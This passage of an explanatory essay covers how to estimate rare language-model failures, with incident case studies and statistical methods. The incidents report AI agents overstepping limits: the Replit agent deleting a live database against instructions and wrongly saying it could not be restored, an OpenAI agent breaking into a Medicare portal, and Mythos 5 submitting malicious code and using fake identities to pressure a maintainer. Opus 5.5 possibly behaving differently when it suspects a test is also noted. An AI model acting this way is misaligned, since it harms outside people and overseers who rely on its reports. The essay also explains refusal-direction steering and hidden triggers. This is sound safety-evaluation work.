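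OpenAI warned that detection errors can distort small shares like these. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. But even if the true number were half the estimate, a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of these people would affect about 600 people a week.

OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations. It chose those conversations because they were especially likely to go wrong, so multiplying the remaining 5% by 1.2 million would not give a weekly number of failures. An answer could also fall short of OpenAI's standard without being dangerous.

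The most relevant figure came from real traffic. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standard for these conversations had become 65% less common, but it didn't publish the rate before or after the change. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

The ChatGPT case therefore clearly meets three of the conditions. Whether it meets the remaining one depends on which inputs count as similar. The failures are probably rare among all messages, or among short conversations about suicide, but they may not be rare among people in crisis who have been talking to ChatGPT for weeks.

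### Agents doing routine work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

Lemkin posted screenshots of the exchange. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent's statement that it "panicked" deserves little weight as an explanation, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of what caused it, and the agent had just been wrong about the backup.

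Nobody was attacking Replit's agent, and losing a live database is serious for most businesses. But Lemkin had already complained that the agent invented data and ignored his instructions, so failures may have been fairly common in this project. Nobody can say whether the deletion was a rare event or a common fault that happened to hit something valuable without knowing how often the agent followed such instructions for other customers.

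The breach of an Australian Medicare website fails the test for another reason. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. On June 19, 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

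OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. On September 10, it emailed the Australian agency's inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and objected mainly that nobody had asked the agent to break in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

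The date of the breach was unclear at first. ABC News reported that the prime minister had said it happened on July 18, but it was still June 18 in California when the agent got in, so someone probably confused the months.

The request was ordinary, but the model wasn't deployed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", and that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The breach is evidence of what an agent may do when it can't get the data it needs, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT's customers would see the same behaviour.

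### A fault that wasn't rare

Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update added instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post being answered, so Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts.

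Some users deliberately encouraged the offensive replies, but the problem didn't depend on unusual wording. The new instructions were part of every input, which raised the risk across a large share of conversations. xAI didn't publish a failure rate, but offensive replies appeared in many separate threads within hours. A few dozen test posts on inflammatory subjects would probably have revealed the fault before release.

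The problem was also much easier to fix than a rare-input failure. xAI removed and changed parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible, then deleted them. Google never identified a comparable line to delete after Gemini's message.

### The missing denominator

Incident reports rarely give the number of similar inputs that went well, and without it they can't establish how rare a failure is. Suppose people send $N$ similar inputs, the average risk over them is $R$, and a share $s$ of the failures becomes public. The expected number of public incidents is

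$$\mathbb{E}[k]=N\,R\,s$$

A news story usually reports one failure, so $k$ is usually 1. If students had sent Gemini 100 million comparable homework questions, and everyone who received a message like this one had made it public, one incident would suggest a risk of about one in 100 million per question. If only one recipient in 100 had made it public, the same incident would suggest a risk of about one in a million. These estimates are rough, because nobody would be calculating them if the message hadn't appeared.

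Companies can do better because they keep logs, but they still have to decide what to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed enough signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

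| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 cybersecurity tests | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million flagged for a closer look | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they describe nearly the same events. The rate with the largest denominator is the least informative, because most of the transcripts it counts presumably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs with the same mistake would give a better estimate of the risk in that situation.

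OpenAI's review of billions of runs raises the same difficulty. The Medicare agent had just failed to get data from another source, so it is more useful to compare its run with others in which an agent couldn't get what it needed. Dividing by all runs would make the behaviour look far rarer than it is in that situation.

Reports also tend to omit much of the input. For a chatbot, the input includes the developer's hidden instructions and everything said earlier in the conversation. For an agent, it also includes every file, web page and error message the agent has read. Lemkin's screenshots show some of what he and the agent wrote, but repeating the deletion would also require a copy of the database and the agent's earlier commands. Privacy is a good reason not to publish this material in full, especially when the user was in crisis, but the company that holds it can still rerun the conversation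 and publish the failure rate.

### Rerunning an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published this kind of rerun for an incident in July 2026. The incident happened during a test, not ordinary use, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

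AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A failure rate of 21% isn't rare, but it applies only to this unusual test. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, although agents also went out of bounds in runs without that mistake. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases it might have missed.

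An obvious explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 mistook the people it targeted for characters in the exercise, since it called them "personas" in the original transcript. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning the scenario offline, with another program simulating the results of each action. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed the misleading references to personas. They then added clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real, and drew 25 samples at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications.

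Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples with 16 clarifications, which puts the true rate for that version above about 89%, with 95% confidence. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples, consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. The explicit ban made a large difference, but the researchers could not detect any effect from information about the maintainer.

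The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. A developer who only asked the model whether the attack was acceptable would have concluded that the clarifications had solved the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that ten models continued an attack in 42% of 2,250 reruns, counting even preparation for an attack as continuing it. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, never did in its 225 runs. That is encouraging, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a safety test, and it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

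These reruns begin when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, so they measure how often it continues an attack, not how often it starts one. For a broader estimate, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results were fabricated.

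Mythos 5's rate was 21% in the original test, 60% in the simulated challenges and 100% in the reruns with 16 clarifications. The studies counted somewhat different actions and used very different inputs. None of these rates applies to ordinary use.

A small number of reruns was enough to be informative here because Mythos 5 failed so often. If Gemini produces its message once in a million attempts at the same conversation, 25 reruns would almost certainly not reproduce it.

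## How can a failure too rare to observe be given a probability?

Suppose a model's query risk on one request is 1 in 10,000. If a tester draws 500 answers, the chance of seeing no failures is $0.9999^{500}$, or about 95%. The tester would then estimate the risk at zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, the tester sees one failure and estimates the risk at 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high. No result from 500 samples gives an estimate close to the true risk. Seeing no failures does show that the risk is probably below 0.6%, but that limit is 60 times the true value.

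More samples help only slowly. For $n$ direct samples of an event with probability $\mu$, the typical relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}$$

Estimating a failure probability by random sampling with an error of 10% requires enough samples to expect about 100 failures. That takes a million samples for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 100 billion for a risk of 1 in a billion. Yang and colleagues timed GPT-2 Small, a model with only about 120 million parameters, on one A100 processor. At that speed, processing 100 billion texts of ten tokens each would take nearly 15 years.

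### Importance sampling

A tester can avoid most of this work by sampling from an altered model that fails often and correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, the tester counts each occurrence of that answer as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Let $p(o)$ be the original model's probability of writing answer $o$ to input $x$, and $g(o)$ the altered model's probability. Multiplying and dividing by $g(o)$ turns the query risk into an average over the altered model's answers:

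$$q(x)=\sum_o p(o)\,h(x,o)=\sum_o g(o)\,\frac{p(o)}{g(o)}\,h(x,o)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim g}\big[w(o)\,h(x,o)\big]$$

The correction is the weight $w(o)=p(o)/g(o)$. A tester with both models can calculate it exactly, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the altered model fails half the time, and the average weight of its failures is 0.0002. Then 500 samples contain about 250 failures, whose weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the risk that direct sampling couldn't measure.

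The precision depends on how much the weights vary. If $r$ is the altered model's failure rate, and $\chi^2$ is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean, a formula in Yang and colleagues' paper gives

$$\left(\text{relative error}\right)^2=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

With equal weights, $\chi^2$ is zero and the 500 samples have a relative error of 4.5%. Direct sampling would need five million samples to match that. If $\chi^2$ is 100, the error is 63%, and 25,000 direct samples would be as accurate. The reduction in samples falls from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 50, although the altered model fails just as often.

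A good altered model therefore has to fail in the same ways as the original, in roughly the same proportions, so one that always writes the same harmful answer would be nearly useless.

### Making an unsafe copy

There is reason to expect that suitable altered models exist. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs. Later training makes those outputs improbable, and partly undoing that training could make them common again.

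Angell and colleagues do this without any retraining. Their estimator, which produced the rewording results described earlier, has five steps:

1. Steer the model. At every layer, they erase a share $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, of the refusal direction, which they find by Arditi and colleagues' method. A larger $\lambda$ makes harmful answers more common but moves the copy further from the original.
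2. Mix in the original. They draw each token from a blend that gives the original model a share $\alpha$ and the steered copy the rest.
3. Switch back. After the first $t$ tokens, the original model writes the rest of the answer.
4. Choose $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $t$ by the cross-entropy method, explained below.
5. Sample answers from the resulting model, judge them, and average the weights of the harmful ones.

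Steps 2 and 3 limit the weights. Because the blend gives every token at least $\alpha$ times its original probability, no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. After the switch, both models assign the same probabilities, so later tokens multiply the weight by 1. The weight is therefore at most $(1/\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a switch after five tokens, that is 100,000. Without the switch, the limit for a 200-token answer would be $10^{200}$, which is too large to be useful. An early switch can still produce many harmful answers because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens.

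The ideal altered model would write only harmful answers, each in proportion to its original probability. Nobody can build it directly, since that would require knowing all the harmful answers in advance. The cross-entropy method finds the closest available substitute. Angell and colleagues sample answers $o_1,\dots,o_k$ using many random settings, then score each candidate setting $\phi$ by

$$\hat L(\phi)=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(o_i)\,h(x,o_i)\,\log g_\phi(o_i)$$

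The best setting has the lowest score, meaning it gives high probability to the harmful answers that matter most under the original model. Scoring a new setting takes one pass through the model per answer and no new samples. For StrongREJECT, the setting was chosen using 10% of the requests and then applied to the rest.

Importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their experiments, and that 500 samples can estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. They also tested sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each and steering towards the trait instead of away from refusal. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and helped most with sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

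The comparison is weak when the risk is low. One failure in 10,000 direct samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any risk from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the direct sample, for which a better estimator would be most useful. The comparison therefore doesn't check the very small estimates in their rewording experiment.

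An estimate of zero is even harder to interpret. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator gave zero for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, while the worst rewording of that request had an estimated risk of 14%. The zero means only that the judge flagged none of the altered model's sampled answers. The original wording might be very safe, or the altered model might have failed to reproduce the original model's harmful answers.

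Importance sampling can also magnify a judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0002, but refusals have an average weight of about 2, because the original model refuses about twice as often as the altered one. If the judge wrongly flags one typical refusal among the 500 answers as harmful, the mistake adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true risk. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the estimate.

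Angell and colleagues also give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations in which a simulated user would write the replies, but they haven't tested these formulas. Longer texts would probably be harder because the two models can differ on more tokens.

### Training the copy

Angell and colleagues need examples of a failure to steer a model towards it, and they need some failures in the sample to choose the settings. This is a problem when the failure is so rare that nobody has seen it. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, starts without any examples and trains the altered model to fail.

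The method separates the failure from the signal that guides the search. The failure can be any yes-or-no property of the output. The signal $S$ is a quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, and that the program can measure even when none of its samples fail. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, for example, $S$ can be the average log-probability of that word at each step. Each round of training draws new texts from the current copy and adjusts a small set of added weights to increase

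$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[S(o_i)-\lambda\,R(o_i)\big]$$

$R$ adds up how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Without this penalty, the copy tends to learn one easy route to the event and repeat it, so the other routes become even rarer in the copy. If the penalty is too strong, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues found that fixed values of $\lambda$ could cause either problem, so their program raises $\lambda$ when the weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After 300 rounds of 128 texts, they freeze the copy and draw new samples for the estimate.

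They could check much rarer events than Angell and colleagues because they chose events with a convenient structure. The main one is that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in a text of $L$ tokens. The model gives a probability for every token at every step, so even a text without $v$ provides information about how likely it was to appear:

$$\Pr[v\text{ appears}]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p(v\mid o_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v\notin o_{<\ell}\}\Big]$$

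Each term is the probability that $v$ appears for the first time at position $\ell$. Yang and colleagues used about a million ordinary texts to measure a probability of 4 in a billion, with a standard error of 0.74%. They then tested whether iterative unalignment could recover such values from yes-or-no counts alone.

For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to be within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes far more computing time than drawing the final samples, but even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing time than direct sampling.

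The method saved much less computation on more complicated events. When three words all had to appear in any order, it used at best one-eleventh as much computation as direct sampling, including training. For the most common event of this kind, which happened about once in 150 texts, it used nearly 150 times as much. The errors were also larger on Gemma-2, the bigger of the two models tested, with about 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues suggest its larger vocabulary may be part of the reason.

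Apart from a side experiment on profanity, none of these events is a safety failure, and the choice of signal for harmful advice is less obvious. The probability of a compliant opening is a natural choice, since suffix searches already use it, but training on it would neglect harmful answers that open in some other way. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary condition, such as the delete command. Many texts with that command wouldn't complete the whole sequence, so some samples would be wasted, but no failures would be excluded.

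Dorman and colleagues use the original model instead of training a copy. Their program cuts a text at a random point, has the model rewrite the ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours higher scores. Repeating this produces a chain of increasingly unusual texts, which the program reweights to recover their original probabilities. In conference slides, Dorman reports a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. Those experiments measured properties such as the readability of stories, and Yang and colleagues object that nobody had independent values for the rarest scores.

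When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word events, it estimated the probability of one event at 6.0 in 10,000, close to the true 6.2 in 10,000. For three events with probabilities below 2 in a million, it never produced the word, despite using 1.38 times the computing time of iterative unalignment. They didn't tune its settings for each event, and doing so might have improved the results. Even with tuning, changing one ending at a time is probably a slow way to reach a failure that has no near misses.

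Another approach extrapolates from models that fail more often. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes measuring the failure rate on interpolated models, where failures are common, and extending the trend back to the original. If equal steps towards the original give failure rates of 30%, 3% and 0.3%, two more steps would suggest 0.003%. The method works with any pass-or-fail test, including a whole red-teaming conversation. But the straight-line trend in the logarithm of the failure rate is an observed pattern and, according to the post, may not hold elsewhere. Extrapolation also lacks a correction like the one that makes importance sampling right on average.

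### When the rare thing is the input

All these methods hold the input fixed and measure how often the answers go wrong. They don't help with a concentrated fault, where the model always fails on a few inputs and never on the rest. In that case, the tester needs the probability of drawing one of those few inputs from a stated input distribution.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose a target token and asked how often a random input would make it the model's most likely next token. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. The measurements are rough at the bottom of the range, because a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many inputs. They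 then gave each estimation method computation equivalent to running 65,536 inputs.

Researchers have compared two approaches, the first of which is importance sampling over inputs. One version uses gradients to pick tokens that make the target output more likely, and another changes an input step by step in a guided random walk. Both weight each input by its probability under the input distribution divided by its probability under the search, so inputs that the search produces too often count for less.

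The second approach extrapolates from the model's internal values. Quadratic logit decomposition records these values just before the final output step for a sample of ordinary inputs. It splits each record into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A sample of 65,536 inputs gives 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if no input in the sample did.

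The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method first rescales the internal values to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $u$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, $u$ and $u^2$ can be uncorrelated even though $u$ determines $u^2$. The method can therefore pair parts that no input would produce together.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling outperformed extrapolation, and that both outperformed direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows why this ranking should be treated with caution. For the rarest targets, the input searches often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates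 with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. In practice, a tester wouldn't have those probabilities, because they are what the tester is trying to estimate.

The losing approach, which works from the model's internal values, could in principle show that a bad behaviour has some probability without finding an input that triggers it. These experiments don't measure that advantage. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search over inputs may never find a convincing sign of that date. So far, researchers have shown only that methods based on internal values can give useful estimates for single tokens in very small models.

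### When bad inputs cluster

If bad inputs resemble one another, a tester can learn where to sample without seeing inside the model. Failures on school maths problems generated from templates follow this pattern, with a small share of the problems causing most of the mistakes. The cross-entropy method works here too, applied to inputs instead of answers. The tester samples problems, sees which ones the model gets wrong, shifts the sampling towards similar problems, and repeats. The tester then weights the results to correct for the shift.

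Suppose 1% of problems have a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the rest have a failure rate of one in a million. The average risk is about 1 in 10,000. If a tester samples 10,000 problems and draws half of them from the risky group, about 50 will fail, as many as in 500,000 problems drawn at random from the whole population. The risky group makes up 1% of the population but 50% of the sample, so the tester counts each of its failures as 0.02 of a failure. The 50 failures then count as 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the average risk.

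This method could distinguish models that look equally good on a benchmark. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes a hundred times as many mistakes as one that is right 99.999% of the time, but both could easily get full marks on a 1,000-question test. The method is easiest to use with templates, where the tester knows which names and numbers can vary and how likely each combination is. Ordinary requests have no such list of parts, so the tester would need another way to describe similar inputs and calculate the weights.

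### Reaching the tail in stages

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $F_1\supset F_2\supset\dots\supset F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

$$\Pr(F_m)=\Pr(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(F_j\mid F_{j-1})$$

Suppose a tester runs four stages, each of which keeps the worst 10% of its cases, and 30% of the cases at the end are failures. The estimated probability of failure is $0.1^4\times0.3$, or 0.00003, even though the tester never has to measure a fraction smaller than one in ten.

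Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this to prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the target model's answers. They measured two failures that waste computing power: running past a length limit, usually 20,000 tokens, and repeating the same phrases.

The method first requires a distribution of prompts that a program can vary smoothly. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, maps them to 40 points in the space that another, usually smaller, model uses to represent tokens, and replaces each point with the nearest token. A small change in the 200 numbers then changes only some of the tokens, or none.

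For answer length, the program tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers. From each of these it makes a chain of small random changes, rejecting any change that shortens the answer below the current threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again. The longest 10% of the new answers set the next threshold.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. At the last stage, about 23% of answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens, which gives a probability of $0.1^3\times0.23$, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have produced less than one such answer on average.

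Some of the failures weren't rare. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts in its first sample. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of those cases, it used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary users, who don't send random strings of tokens. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Claude. Changing the model that supplies the token space can change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B had a 55% probability of running past 20,000 tokens with its own token space and a 0.9% probability with Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Researchers can still use the results to compare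 models if every model gets the same distribution of prompts.

In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. Single runs are noisier. When they raised the token limit for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 20,000 to 100,000, the estimated probability of an answer reaching the limit rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. The true probability can't have risen, because any answer that reaches 100,000 tokens has also passed 20,000. A difference of less than a factor of two between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

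Ties can also distort the result. If 40% of the answers share the threshold length, the stage keeps 40% of the cases, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1. Eshra and colleagues don't correct for this in their program. In one test with a smaller set of random numbers, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and they reported no probability for that run.

Parulekar and Liu use the same kind of staged sampling on a model's internal values. Their method starts from combinations of values that should be typical of real inputs and moves through such combinations towards those that produce the target token. It returns zero less often than input searches do, and it doesn't assume that parts of the internal values are independent. But it relies on a fitted description of which internal values are typical, so any error in that description affects the estimate.

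Whether it beats quadratic logit decomposition depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. For a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, the Itakura-Saito loss, is

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-\log\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, so quadratic logit decomposition can score better because its errors are mostly overestimates. When the two errors are penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method does better in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties in the two-layer model. They suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates. That is reasonable if the auditors are only deciding whether to investigate further, but a bias of unknown size makes it hard to tell whether a risk is acceptable.

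### How the methods compare

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to one input | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Failures that the copy rarely produces; judge mistakes |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to one input | Weights | About one in a billion, for the appearance of a token | A search signal that misses some failures |
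| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Weights, plus the exact probability of each input | About one in a billion, in tiny models | Finding no bad input and returning zero |
| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Internal values | About one in a billion, in tiny models | Treating dependent quantities as independent |
| Staged sampling of internal values (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Internal values | About one in a billion, in tiny models | A poor description of typical internal values |
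| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Inputs, and also answers for the commercial models | Answers only | No lower than 2 in 10,000 | Artificial prompts; ties |

Researchers have checked estimation methods at probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for particular tokens. For answers that a judge counts as harmful, the checks stop at about 1 in 10,000, mainly because researchers have no shortcut for finding the true probability of a harmful answer and have to count failures directly.

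### Failures the altered model never produces

Importance sampling is right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of the error. Suppose a model can fail on a request in two ways. It writes openly harmful instructions with probability 0.00004 and hides them in a story with probability 0.00006, so the total risk is 0.0001. The altered model writes the open instructions in half of its answers but the harmful story in only one in a million.

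In 500 samples, the tester sees about 250 sets of open instructions, each with a weight of 0.00008, and estimates the risk at 0.00004, which misses 60% of the true risk. Repeating the experiment usually gives nearly the same answer, and the weights look perfectly even. About once in 2,000 repetitions, a harmful story turns up with a weight of 60 and pushes the estimate to 0.12, which is 1,200 times the true risk. These rare overestimates make the method right on average, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get the low figure.

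Yang and colleagues warn that a tester can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered model covers unobserved failures. They tested a mild version of this problem by training a copy of the model to produce the word "connect", then using that copy to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error grew when the event also included texts with other words instead of "connect", and when it required other words in addition to "connect".

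Staged sampling can miss failures in a similar way. It works well for length because an answer of 2,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. A model with a hidden trigger may behave perfectly until the exact trigger appears, and in that case intermediate scores can't guide the search towards it. If none of the prompts kept at an early stage is close to the trigger, the later stages will explore only the other failures.

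A tester can reduce the danger by building several altered models in different ways, such as steering, fine-tuning and prompting, and sampling from each. The combined sample covers any failure that at least one of the models produces often. Reading the failures also helps, because failures that all have the same form suggest that the search was too narrow. Neither precaution helps with a failure that none of the altered models produces.

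Importance sampling is therefore better at showing that a risk is high than that it is low. Its estimates are never negative, and on average they don't exceed the true risk, so the chance of an estimate at least 20 times too high is at most 5%. If the judge is accurate, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 shows with 95% confidence that the true risk is above 1 in 200,000. The estimate gives no matching upper limit, because the altered model's samples may not include the failures that account for almost all of the risk. To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 without assuming anything about what the failures look like, the tester still needs about 30,000 samples from the original model with no failures.

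## Can tests before release predict failures after it?

Developers must decide whether to release a model before most of its inputs exist, but they can estimate query risk only for inputs they already have. Researchers have tried to predict failures on future inputs in two ways. One is to measure how the worst risk grows within a small test set and extend the trend. The other is to replay real conversations with the new model in place of the old one.

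### Extending a trend from a small test

A thousand jailbreak prompts can all fail in a test and still differ in how close they came to working. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast what will happen with far more prompts. They first convert each query risk $p$ to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

A higher risk gives a higher score. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs in the population whose score exceeds $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the riskiest inputs, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

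$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

Now let $Q(n)$ be the score that one input in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n))=1/n$, so

$$\log\frac1n=aQ(n)+b\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

(The paper prints the last formula with $-b$ where the derivation gives $+b$.) To find $a$ and $b$, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. With 1,000 test inputs, those ten points run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line continues from there. Converting the score back to a probability gives

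$$-\log p=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs therefore shrinks $-\log p$ by the same proportion.

As an invented example with two points instead of ten, suppose the highest query risk is 1 in a million among 100 inputs and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 inputs. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

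| Number of inputs | $-\log p$ for the worst input | Worst-query risk | Result of extending $\log p$ itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | 100 |

A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 inputs would most likely have seen no failures. But anyone who came across the worst of 100,000 inputs would need only about 60 tries to get a harmful answer. The last column shows why the score takes a logarithm twice. Extending a straight line in $\log p$ soon gives probabilities above 1, whereas the score can rise without limit while the probability stays below 1.

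The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample, once rescaled, follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially and so looks straight on a logarithmic scale. They justify this by analogy with training, where a model's average $-\log p$ on new text falls roughly as a power of the computation used. Picking the worst of $n$ inputs is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether it works.

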